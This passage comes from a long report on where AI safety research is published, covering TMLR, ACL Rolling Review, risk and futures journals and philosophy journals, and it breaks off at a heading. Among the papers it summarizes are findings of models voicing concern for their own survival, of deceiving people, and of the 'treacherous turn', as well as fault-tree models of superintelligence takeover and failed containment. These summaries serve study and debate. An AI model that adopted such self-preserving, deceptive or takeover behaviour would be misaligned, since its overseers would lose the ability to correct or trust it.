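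These papers would not fit in a conference's ten pages or the 35 pages that *ACM Computing Surveys* allows. TMLR has no page limit, although it gives reviewers more time for papers over 12 pages. It was also much faster for Anwar and colleagues, who posted their preprint in April 2024 and published in TMLR the same year, than *ACM Computing Surveys* was for Ji and colleagues, whose alignment survey took two years to appear.

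TMLR's question about evidence is harder to apply to a research agenda than to an experiment. Reviewers can check whether Anwar and colleagues describe earlier work correctly and whether each problem they list is still open. But TMLR does not ask reviewers to judge whether an accurate list leaves out the most important problems. For surveys, it asks for trends, suggestions of new problems and new connections between papers.

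TMLR also publishes surveys of narrower fields. In September 2025 it gave a Survey Certification to a review of representation engineering by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues. Researchers in this field find patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns to change the model's behavior.

Interpretability is well represented among the experiments. TMLR's *Accepted papers* for August 2026 include a Featured paper by Makou, Niu and colleagues, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. It examines how the inputs researchers use affect which circuit, or part of a network, they identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. This matters for safety because a circuit found on one set of prompts may be a poor guide to what the model does on others. Two more papers that month try to improve sparse autoencoders, which separate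 a network's activity into features that people can understand.

Other papers study how models behave. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, by Slama, Souly and colleagues, also from August 2026, examines when the preferences that language models express predict what they do. Another paper from that month, by Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, examines safety failures when users mix languages in one prompt.

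TMLR has also given its more selective labels to such work. In December 2025 it awarded both the Featured and the J2C Certification to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, by Gema, Hägele and colleagues. They built tasks on which language models did worse when reasoning for longer, for example because irrelevant details distracted them. One model also expressed more concern for its own survival after longer reasoning. The reviewed version came out about five months after the July preprint, soon enough that the models in the experiments were still in use.

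TMLR is a better place to publish replications than most conferences. Safety researchers often test a few models and hope that the result holds for others, but a paper that only checks this usually won't count as novel. Since 2023, TMLR has worked with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual call for replications. In July 2025, it gave a Reproducibility Certification to a paper by Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues that repeated a study of what happens inside a language model when its prompt contradicts a fact it has learned, for example by naming the wrong maker of a phone.

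The next month TMLR certified van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues' replication of *Cooperate or Collapse*. In the original experiment, several language-model agents shared a resource, such as a lake of fish, and had to avoid using it up. This ability matters more as companies deploy AI agents in large groups, so it is useful for a second team to run the experiment.

TMLR has no certification specifically for safety work. When the journal opened, its editors hoped that guest editors or committees would award certifications for special topics, perhaps together with a workshop. Several smaller conferences, including ones on reinforcement learning and on learning from graphs, now present TMLR papers in this way. A committee of alignment specialists could do the same and mark the accepted papers it considers important. This would resemble the special issues of the 2010s, but the committee would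 have less power over what gets published, because TMLR's reviewers would already have accepted every paper.

### Does acceptance mean much?

Some researchers will see a TMLR paper as a weak credential, because the journal accepts so many submissions and does not require them to be important. TMLR accepted half of its 2024 submissions, compared with about a quarter at NeurIPS and ICLR. Someone who reads only the title and venue learns that three reviewers and an editor found the claims adequately supported, but almost nothing about whether the paper matters.

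But a low acceptance rate is not very informative either if chance strongly affects which papers get in. In the two NeurIPS experiments described earlier, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Much of that disagreement was probably about significance and novelty, which TMLR keeps out of the decision. TMLR's decisions may therefore be more consistent, but this is only a guess, because no one has run the same experiment there.

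Many users of safety research also need to know whether its findings are correct. A company deciding whether to rely on a method for catching deceptive models cares much more about whether it works, and under what conditions, than about whether reviewers thought the idea was original.

TMLR's checks for correctness are limited. Reviewers of a short paper have two weeks, they decide whether to look at the appendix, and TMLR does not ask them to rerun the experiments. Safety papers often put their prompts and detailed results in the appendix, where problems with an experiment may be easiest to see. Authors can also get a paper accepted by scaling back its claims. Acceptance then covers only the reduced claims, but the first preprint and any news stories about it may still contain the original ones.

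The public reviews make up for some of this. A reader who doubts a result can see whether a reviewer had the same doubt, how the authors replied and what they changed. JAIR and JMLR don't routinely publish any of this. Reading the reviews takes time and some expertise, though, and a university committee is more likely to check whether the journal is in Scopus, which approved TMLR for indexing in January 2025.

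Certifications are quicker to read, but the J2C label depends on a judgment of importance, which TMLR excludes from its acceptance decisions. The same three reviewers judge whether the paper deserves a place at a conference, and they are probably no better at predicting importance than NeurIPS reviewers. If they underrate a paper, its authors miss the chance to present a poster, but TMLR still publishes it.

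## How does ACL Rolling Review handle language model safety papers?

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) reviews papers for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society for research on language technology. Unlike TMLR, it does not publish papers itself; the conferences choose which ones to publish. ARR accepts submissions on any aspect of how computers process language, which includes much of the research on language model safety but not, for example, a general theory of how agents pursue goals.

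### One review, then a choice of conference

Authors submit to a common pool, with a limit of eight pages for long papers and four for short ones. An area chair oversees each paper, and three reviewers assess it without knowing who wrote it. The area chair then writes a meta-review that weighs the reviews and gives the paper an overall score.

If the authors are satisfied, they can "commit" the paper to a conference, which means sending it there with its reviews. The conference's senior area chairs make recommendations, and its program chairs decide whether to accept the paper for the main program, accept it for the *Findings* series or reject it. Authors who are not satisfied can revise the paper and resubmit it to ARR in a later cycle.

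ARR used to run a cycle every two months. It moved to ten-week cycles in May 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog*. ACL proposed the change to give area chairs more time to write meta-reviews and chase late reviewers.

The August 2026 cycle allowed 101 days from the submission deadline to the final decision. That is about the same as TMLR's median of 97 days in 2024, but authors who just miss an ACL Rolling Review deadline have to wait for the next cycle. EACL, the European conference, set the submission deadline for 3 August. Reviews were due on 7 September, and authors had six days to reply before a five-day discussion with the reviewers. Meta-reviews came out on 8 October, authors had until 11 October to commit their papers, and EACL promised decisions by 12 November.

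Many papers never reach the second step, in which authors commit them to a conference. ACL's largest annual conference, also called ACL, received 12,148 submissions for 2026, but authors committed only 6,564 papers, as the program chairs report in the proceedings (ACL (2026)). The chairs accepted 2,296 papers for the main program (18.9% of all submissions) and 2,163 for *Findings* (17.8%). Together, these are about two-thirds of the committed papers. Much of the selection therefore happens when authors see their scores and decide not to commit a paper.

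A high ARR score does not guarantee acceptance at a conference. In ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), the peer review committee describes authors' frustration when a conference rejects a paper that did well at ARR. The committee was considering letting ARR decide which papers get into *Findings*. ARR would then be much more like a journal, because good reviews would be enough to get a paper published.

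### Scores, revisions and the ethics checklist

On ARR's 2025 review form, reviewers gave separate scores for how sound a paper was and how exciting they found it, and an overall score from 1 to 5. An overall score of 4 meant the paper belonged at a conference, 3 meant it belonged in *Findings*, and 2 meant the authors should revise it for the next cycle.

Low meta-review scores restrict resubmission. A paper that scores 1.5 has to skip a cycle. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) says that a paper that scores 1 can never be resubmitted, although another passage in the same rules seems to allow it after a complete rewrite. Authors also can't avoid a bad review by presenting the paper as new, because ARR treats it as a revision even if they add experiments or shift the topic substantially.

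Authors who submit a revision must answer every weakness the reviewers raised. The paper goes back to the same reviewers where possible, unless the authors ask for different ones. New reviewers see the old reviews only after submitting their own. This process suits safety experiments well. If a reviewer doubts that a result holds for larger models, the authors can spend a cycle testing some, and the same reviewer can check the new results.

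Authors must also include a section on the paper's limitations and fill in a checklist on responsible research. According to ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022), every ARR submission since December 2021 had included the checklist. It covers topics like the work's risks, how data labelers were treated, and the use of AI tools. ARR can reject a paper without review if the answers are misleading. Since 2025, ACL has published the checklists of accepted papers.

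Reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee, for instance if it explains how to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions. ACL had 171 ethics reviewers for its 2026 conference. ARR keeps submissions private unless the authors choose to make them public, so the committee can see such a paper before other readers do. But since February 2024, ARR has allowed authors to post preprints at any time, so the paper may already be public.

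### Reviews that readers cannot see

ARR and TMLR both use OpenReview, but ARR keeps its reviews confidential, so readers of a safety paper cannot see what doubts the reviewers raised.

ARR asks participants to donate reviews for research on peer review, so some become public later, but a reader can't count on finding the reviews of a particular paper. ACL Rolling Review's *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* allows donated material on accepted papers to become public after acceptance, and keeps material on other papers confidential for two years after submission.

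The OpenReview flaw that exposed ICLR's authors and reviewers in November 2025 also affected ACL Rolling Review (ARR). It revealed the identity of an area chair or senior area chair on nine papers. ARR replaced these chairs, partly to reduce the risk of retaliation for a negative meta-review.

### Where safety papers go

Authors choose a subject area when they submit, which helps ACL Rolling Review (ARR) find an area chair and reviewers who know the topic. In April 2024, ARR's *Area Keywords at ARR* listed 26 areas, none of them for safety. Red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) came under "Language Modeling", and adversarial attacks came under "Interpretability". "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" was already a separate area, covering unfair treatment of social groups, data ethics, and policy and governance.

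A safety area had appeared by February 2025. The EMNLP call for papers on LINGUIST List, *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*, listed "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" (large language models) first among its topics. ACL's *Main Conference* call for 2026 listed the same area alongside the one for ethics and bias.

Other conferences do not consistently list a safety area. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* for 2026 listed "LLM Security" instead, and EACL's call for 2027 listed neither. NAACL and COLING shared a cycle in October 2026, but NAACL's *main conference papers* call kept safety and alignment separate from ethics, while COLING's *32nd International Conference on Computational Linguistics* call combined them as "Ethics, Bias, Fairness, Alignment and Security". ARR's own general list still has no safety area.

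These labels affect whether a paper reaches reviewers who know the problem. For EACL, a researcher submitting an experiment on whether models hide their goals would have had to choose among areas such as language modeling, interpretability, agents and ethics.

The program chairs of EMNLP 2025 and ACL 2026 did not break down their totals by area. The best available count comes from *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), which EMNLP accepted for its main program. The paper reviews nearly 300 safety publications from ACL conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. English-only papers rose from 26 in 2023 to 118 in 2024, and papers covering other languages rose from 8 to 35, so safety research at these venues more than quadrupled in the year before it got its own area.

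Yong and colleagues focused mainly on the gap between languages. Even widely spoken languages other than English received little attention, and researchers rarely studied any of them on its own. This matters because companies offer the same models around the world, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language.

### What the safety papers study

Datasets do well at these conferences. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2025), an ACL paper, presents one of the largest for safety, with 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs, and labels for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. Its lead author also led the alignment survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*.

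Ji and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A model that refuses every question is harmless but useless, and a single rating would not show which quality the annotator meant. With two ratings, developers can train a model to be as helpful as possible while limiting harm. Ji and colleagues also used the labels to train a filter that recognizes how severe a harm is. The answers came from models in the Llama family, so the dataset may miss harms that only more capable models can cause.

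Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, studied harm that is harder to label because it happens later. Their system simulates how a model's advice might spread through society and uses the predicted effects to improve the advice. They also wrote 100 scenarios in which a harmless-looking request leads to indirect harm. Their method improved results on these scenarios by more than 20%, and its answers beat those of strong alternatives over 70% of the time on existing safety tests.

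ACL published the paper in *Findings*. Sun and colleagues call the system a proof of concept, which is fair, since a model that predicts harm in a simulation may still be wrong about a real society.

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, by Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, is a short paper at ACL 2026. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Mushtaq and colleagues trained two models, each with about seven billion parameters, to stop refusing requests in a single area, such as cybersecurity. The models then also refused fewer harmful requests in some other areas. Adding a few examples from those areas to the training largely restored the refusals there. The result is useful to anyone who wants to relax one of a model's restrictions, but two small models are weak evidence about the much larger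 ones that companies sell.

### The society's two journals

ACL also has two true journals, each with its own review process. *Computational Linguistics* (CL) dates from 1974 and publishes long articles and surveys. *Transactions of the ACL* (TACL) published its first volume in 2013 and takes papers closer to conference length.

TACL accepts submissions every month. An action editor normally gets three double-blind reviews and can accept the paper, accept it on condition that the authors make specific changes, or reject it with or without an invitation to resubmit. The journal's decision is final and doesn't need a conference's approval.

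Researchers who publish in TACL or CL can still give a talk or present a poster at ACL's conferences, which reserve room for papers from both journals. The ACL 2026 program included only 27 papers from TACL and 4 from CL, compared with the 4,459 that the conference accepted through ARR. EMNLP 2025 included 15 from TACL and 2 from CL, according to ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

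The journals' most useful contributions to safety have probably been on interpretability. In *Probing Classifiers*, a 2022 survey in CL, Yonatan Belinkov examined a common way to find out what a language model represents internally. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a sentence from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, that activity contains the information, but the model may not be using it.

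In *Amnesic Probing* (TACL, 2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether models rely on the properties that probes find in them. They removed the information about a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activity and measured how much worse its predictions became. How easily a probe could find a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. Researchers who now train probes to detect deception face the same problem.

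Both journals have also published work closer to the conferences' safety areas. In 2024, CL published a long survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues of bias and fairness in language models. The same year, TACL published a study by Shi, Wang and colleagues of software that detects machine-written text. Using language models to replace words or change the writing style weakened every detector they tried.

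### The surge of May 2026

ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) confirms that submissions rose from about 10,000 in the January cycle to over 17,000 in the May cycle. The table compares the two cycles, and its last two rows assume three reviews and one area chair per paper.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
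| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Reviews per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 | +32% |
| Papers per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

ARR responded by lowering the qualifications for reviewers and assigning more reviewing work to authors who had submitted several papers. Some of these authors had asked for a light load but then learned that the request form applied only to volunteers. ARR apologized for giving so little warning and admitted that the extra work might make the reviews worse. It also let authors withdraw their papers without the usual penalty.

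Reviewing had been under strain for some time. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* explains that ARR had required at least one author of each paper to volunteer as a reviewer since April 2024, but some big laboratories named the same senior person on all their submissions. From May 2025, ARR expected all qualified authors to review, but more than half of the papers in that cycle were still missing at least one review at the deadline.

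Authors who neglect their reviewing duties can lose the right to submit or commit their own papers. At first, ARR punished only reviewers who had at least three papers, ignored several reminders and delivered nothing. This rule applied to 69 of the 13,048 reviewers for EMNLP 2025. In its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025), ARR threatened to stop late reviewers from seeing the reviews of their own papers.

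ARR has also tried to improve what reviewers write. Since March 2026, reviewers have been able to paste their criticisms into REVAS, a tool that flags comments that are vague or hard to act on. In May, the tool's developers added checks for common bad reasons to reject a paper, such as that its topic is too niche or its method too simple. Safety papers on unfamiliar problems could benefit from these checks. In the first trial, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the edited reviews scored better, but only by the tool's own measure. REVAS processes only the review, not the paper, so it can't check whether a criticism is correct.

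Invented references have been easier to catch. The ACL 2026 chairs found citations to nonexistent work in over 100 papers they had already accepted, and rejected those papers just before publication. Software flagged the suspicious references, and people checked each one. ARR's reviewers had caught many other cases, but these papers had passed both steps of the review process.

The biggest change came in October 2026, when ARR began limiting the number of papers it reviews to what its reviewers can handle. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) guarantees a review only to papers whose authors name a qualified person to serve as a reviewer or chair in that cycle. The rest enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and ARR rejects the losers without review. Each named person can support at most two papers and does up to ten reviews in return. Two papers need six reviews,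 leaving up to four for papers in the lottery. Each author may also submit at most 20 papers per cycle, including at most five as first author.

ARR defended the policy with figures from May, when 38% of submissions came from authors with no available publication record. Most of these authors had submitted only one paper, so a free first submission for newcomers would not have solved the problem.

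Safety researchers new to these conferences face a similar rule at ICLR. At ARR, they can nominate someone who is not an author, but that person must know the paper and vouch that it is ready for a leading conference. ARR also plans to match newcomers with mentors and let people with equivalent experience apply to qualify.

The lottery also applies to revised papers, so a team could spend ten weeks on the experiments its reviewers asked for, then lose the draw and have nobody read the results.

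## What do risk, futures and policy journals publish on AI catastrophe?

A paper about a disaster that has never happened is hard to place in an AI journal because it usually has no experiment or theorem. JAIR, for one, expects evidence or theoretical analysis behind every claim. *Risk Analysis* and *Futures* publish work that assesses such disasters using scenarios and expert estimates of quantities that cannot be measured. Nuclear engineers routinely use these methods to estimate the chance of a meltdown at plants that have never had one. *Global Policy* publishes arguments about which problems governments should tackle first.

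Futures studies, the academic study of possible futures, has been particularly open to the subject. Introducing a special issue of *Futures* on catastrophic threats, Baum and Tonn (2015) wrote that the field's journals had already published several special issues and symposia on such threats, as well as many separate articles. An editor at one of these journals could therefore treat a paper on AI catastrophe as part of a topic the field already covers.

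Risk researchers have also published outside risk journals. Two of their most detailed models of an AI catastrophe appeared in JETAI and *Informatica*, minor computing journals that had run special issues on AGI.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe*, used a fault tree, which starts from a disaster and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Logic gates connect the events. An event above an AND gate requires all the events directly below the gate, while an event above an OR gate requires only one of them. The nuclear industry developed the method, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report.

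The model covers one kind of scenario. People build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software, it becomes superintelligent, and it gains enough power to dominate the world. It then uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum broke this into six conditions, all joined by AND gates:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
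3. Attempts to contain the AI fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The catastrophe happens only if all six conditions hold, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, provided that each is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold.

The tree also has OR gates further down. A seed AI could have a new design or be a complete simulation of a human brain. The simulation requires three steps: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 50% chance of succeeding and that a new design has a 40% chance. The simulation then has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.875 × 0.6), or 47.5%.

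Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They used the tree to show where people could intervene. For example, review boards might stop a large project to imitate the brain more easily than they could stop an AI that emerged from existing computer networks. They did not know how the conditions combined in the part of the tree about which safety measures an AI would need, so they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?" there.

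Whether a fault tree uses an OR gate or an AND gate can change the result a great deal. In their accepted manuscript, dated April 2016, Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they require both failures. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% with the OR gate and 25% with the AND gate. A reviewer with some practice in fault trees could notice this inconsistency without knowing anything about AI.

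### Putting numbers on the tree

Later in 2017, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy added probabilities in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They took the probabilities from a dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel, who disagreed about three of the six conditions.

On containment, Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel thought that an AI with bad values would give itself away before it learned to lie convincingly. Bostrom considered human values very hard to build into a machine, whereas Goertzel thought them harder to learn than most concepts but not extraordinarily hard. Bostrom also expected an AI to protect its original goals, while Goertzel suggested that superintelligent minds might converge on shared values.

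Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability, then weighted the two probabilities by how convincing they found the arguments. For convenience, they set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
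| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| **Catastrophe (product)** | **0.51** | **0.10** | | **0.25** |

For containment, the combined figure is (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.5), or 0.51. Multiplying the three combined figures gives about 25%.

Baum and colleagues had little confidence in this result. They thought 25% was probably too high because it was far from certain that anyone would build a seed AI. If the probability of someone building one were 0.2 instead of 1, the result would fall to 5%. They also acknowledged that Bostrom and Goertzel could both be wrong, in which case the probability could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

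The model was more useful for showing how safety measures can conflict. Confining an AI more strictly makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also deprive the AI of the human contact it needs to learn human values. If stricter confinement cut the probability of containment failing from 0.51 to 0.40 but raised the probability of the AI failing to learn human values from 0.55 to 0.75, the total risk would rise from 25% to 27%. These changes are invented, but a developer would need real estimates of both effects before deciding how strictly to confine a system.

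Averaging the two experts is harder to defend. Louis Anthony Cox, in *Combining Diverse Expert Opinions in Risk Analysis Using Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026), argues that averaging probabilities can hide important differences in how experts think causes work. He would compare their causal models first and accept that some cannot be reconciled. His examples concern air pollution and formaldehyde, but the criticism applies here. Bostrom and Goertzel had different expectations of how AI systems would behave, and neither position implies a 25% risk.

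### Bostrom's case for making extinction a priority

The fault tree concerns how likely a catastrophe is. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (*Global Policy*, volume 4, issue 1, pages 15–31), Bostrom (2013) asked how much it matters to make one slightly less likely. The paper covers all existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's entire future, and has little to do with AI in particular.

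Bostrom's argument multiplies a reduction in extinction risk by the number of future lives at stake. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom also gave far larger estimates that included space settlement and digital minds, but the argument works without them.

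From this he derived a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A government that followed the rule would prioritise a small reduction in extinction risk over many projects with large, certain benefits.

The calculation assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will probably have its long future. *High Risk, Low Reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2023), challenges this assumption. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely, but not the later risks, would raise the average to five. The extra century is valuable but nowhere near 10^16 lives. Bostrom's conclusion therefore also requires that the risk soon fall to a very low level and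 stay there. Some people expect a safe superintelligence to achieve this, but that needs a separate argument.

In a review in *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to this style of reasoning, though not to Bostrom's paper in particular. They argue that researchers should focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on the companies, infrastructure and politics that would have to produce it. This is a fair complaint about the figure of 10^-8, because nobody can tell whether a policy reduces extinction risk by that much or not at all. It is a weaker reason to ignore the risk, since a probability that nobody can measure need not be small. Bostrom's argument shows that a real reduction would be very valuable, but a government choosing between two AI policies would still have to estimate their effects.

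### Classifications and systematic reviews

In 2018 *Futures* published a special issue on existential and catastrophic risk, edited by the philosopher Adrian Currie. According to CSER, it had fifteen papers, many of them first presented at a 2016 conference in Cambridge. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) introduced the collection.

Two of the papers proposed ways to classify catastrophes. One, *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, considered vulnerabilities and exposures as well as the usual hazards. For AI, this means asking both what a powerful machine might do and how badly a society would suffer if its systems failed. A country that runs its electricity, banks and hospitals on one AI model is vulnerable even if the model has no hostile goals. A policy researcher can study that vulnerability without predicting when superintelligence will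 arrive.

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) is a systematic review, which uses a fixed procedure to find everything published on a question. It followed PRISMA, a reporting standard common in medicine. On 26 August 2020, McLean, Read and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and ACM's database for terms such as "artificial superintelligence" together with words such as "risk" or "safety". They found 136 records, or 97 after removing duplicates. They kept 17 after reading the titles and abstracts, and 11 after reading the full texts. The reference lists of those 11 articles led them to five more, for a total of 16.

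Eight of the 16 papers were philosophical discussions and five used modelling. Two examined whether existing laws and risk standards were adequate for AGI, and one surveyed public opinion. Only three specified what the AGI would do, such as drive a vehicle. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six categories, including escape from human control, unsafe goals and poor management.

The procedure is easy to repeat, but it left out most of the field. McLean and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles, while most technical safety researchers published in the formats they excluded, which were conference papers, books and arXiv preprints. Both fault-tree papers are among the 16, so two of the five modelling papers describe the same tree. JETAI published the review online in August 2021, a year after the search, but didn't place it in an issue until 2023, according to the MIT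 AI Risk Repository.

Bareis and colleagues found far more papers when they searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024. They retrieved 233 records and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that were not mainly about AI and existential risk. They used different search terms and criteria, so the two totals don't measure how fast the literature grew. They chose these databases because they expected indexed journals to scrutinise arguments closely, but they found many bold claims with little support. Some papers, for example, predicted that AI would become conscious without explaining how.

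### AI in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 and 2026

*Risk Analysis*, the journal of the Society for Risk Analysis, published a special issue on AI in April 2025. *Artificial intelligence for risk analysis and the risks of artificial intelligence* (Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2025) introduces 14 papers, only one of which is about an AI takeover. The others cover subjects such as maritime accidents, tunnel construction and a swarm of cloakroom robots.

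*Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models* (Baum, 2025) compares a list of abilities that an AI might need to take over the world, mostly from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, with published evidence about language models. The abilities are improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. A seventh condition is having dangerous goals. The paper expresses the risk as the probability that a system could take over multiplied by the probability that it would do so with catastrophic results, but gives no numbers because Baum considered the theory too uncertain.

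Baum concluded that the models of 2023 and early 2024 fell well short, especially in planning. They mostly served as tools for human hackers and scientists, and people still did most of the research that improved them. Baum therefore saw little need for aggressive regulation yet, but advised governments to watch for changes and act more firmly if warning signs appeared.

Several of these findings were out of date by late 2026. Leading models now carry out long tasks as agents, find and exploit security flaws, and do a growing share of AI research. By Baum's reasoning, this improves the case for stronger regulation.

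Baum also cited experiments in which language models deceived people, and more advanced models did so more successfully. This evidence is relevant to the fault tree because in 2017 Baum and colleagues had given Bostrom's treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1, partly because AI systems were far from able to outwit people with lies. Raising the weight to 1 increases the estimated risk only from 25% to 30%, because Baum and colleagues had assumed from the start that this disagreement made little difference to containment.

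Bier and colleagues introduced a second volume in March 2026. In that month's issue, Wang, Deng and colleagues studied which risks patients care about (*A Comprehensive Risk Analysis Framework for Medical AI*, 2026). They used software to sort 1,618 articles from a Chinese health news site by topic and identified eight kinds of risk, which they reduced to six after interviewing 21 patients. They then surveyed 396 patients online using choice-based conjoint analysis, which measures how much each risk affects people's choices between options that combine the risks in different ways.

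Data quality accounted for 30.2% of the patients' preferences, privacy and security for 29.5%, social bias for 19.1%, system performance for 13.7%, legal liability for 6.9% and "algorithm inference" for 0.6%. The percentages measure what matters to patients, who may not know which failures are most likely, so a hospital could use them to decide what to explain to patients but not what to fix first.

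Some recent work deals more directly with catastrophe. In the December 2025 issue, Walsh (2025) presented two frameworks, one quantitative and one qualitative, for judging how much AI increases the risk of a biological attack, and applied both to hypothetical scenarios.

*Futures* continues to publish on expert forecasting. The references in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) include two *Futures* articles on Delphi studies, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' answers. Researchers can also release such studies as preprints. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026), a preprint with 187 co-authors, reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. Across most risks, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors.

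### What reviewers can check, and who cites the work

Reviewers for *Risk Analysis* can judge whether a fault tree is consistent, whether its probabilities are independent and whether a survey supports its percentages. Reviewers at a policy journal can judge whether a recommendation follows from its premises. Few reviewers at either kind of journal would know whether a claim about a language model is still true, or whether it depends on the test's wording. For example, Baum's evidence on planning included GPT-4's failure to write a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed. A machine learning reviewer would probably have asked whether other prompts or newer models did better. Baum acknowledged that much of the research on language models had not been peer reviewed, so the journal's reviewers could not rely on earlier checks.

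Submitting to an AI journal does not guarantee technical review. In JETAI, McLean and colleagues listed "Google's DeepMind" as an example of a narrow AI system, although it is a company, and got ACM's name wrong. These errors don't affect the count of 16 papers, but they suggest that nobody from machine learning read the article closely. Political errors also get through. Bareis and colleagues wrote that the investor Marc Andreessen helped bring the existential-risk agenda into US policy, although he has publicly dismissed fears of AI extinction.

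Machine learning researchers probably cite little of this work, though the evidence is thin. Other risk modellers do use it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 preprint, discusses what is evidently Barrett and Baum's model of the major pathways to a superintelligence catastrophe. RePEc, an economics index, lists papers on asteroids, population policy and effective altruism among those that cite Bostrom's 2013 article, but it would miss most machine learning papers.

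*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to basic safety concepts, so they are unlikely to have read about them in *Risk Analysis* or *Global Policy*. The experts who knew least about safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Reading more might change their minds, but the pattern may also exist because people who are already worried read more about the subject.

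## What do philosophy and ethics journals publish on AI safety?

Philosophy journals will consider an argument about AI catastrophe even if it contains no experiment or probability estimate. Referees mainly judge whether the premises are plausible and whether the conclusion follows. Philosophers publish mostly in journals, partly because departments expect articles from the people they hire.

### Acceptance rates and submission limits

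The leading general philosophy journals accept fewer than one submission in ten, and the most selective accept roughly one in twenty, though few publish regular figures. TMLR, by comparison, accepted half its submissions in 2024. A decision can take from a few weeks to most of a year.

Some journals also limit how often an author can submit. *Mind* allows each corresponding author one submission in any twelve months, and apparently counts papers that its editors reject without review, according to Leiter Reports' *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period?* Readers of that blog reported the same limit at *Philosophical Review* and a limit of two submissions a year at the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. *Noûs* and *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* instead stop accepting new manuscripts part of the time.

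One reader had just received a desk rejection for a paper that several other journals had sent to referees. At *Mind*, an unlucky decision like that would bar the author from submitting for a year. The reader still thought the limits were reasonable because they discourage people from submitting papers with almost no chance of acceptance. Another reader called the limits a disservice to the profession and thought the journals should expand their reviewing instead.

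### The *Philosophical Studies* issue

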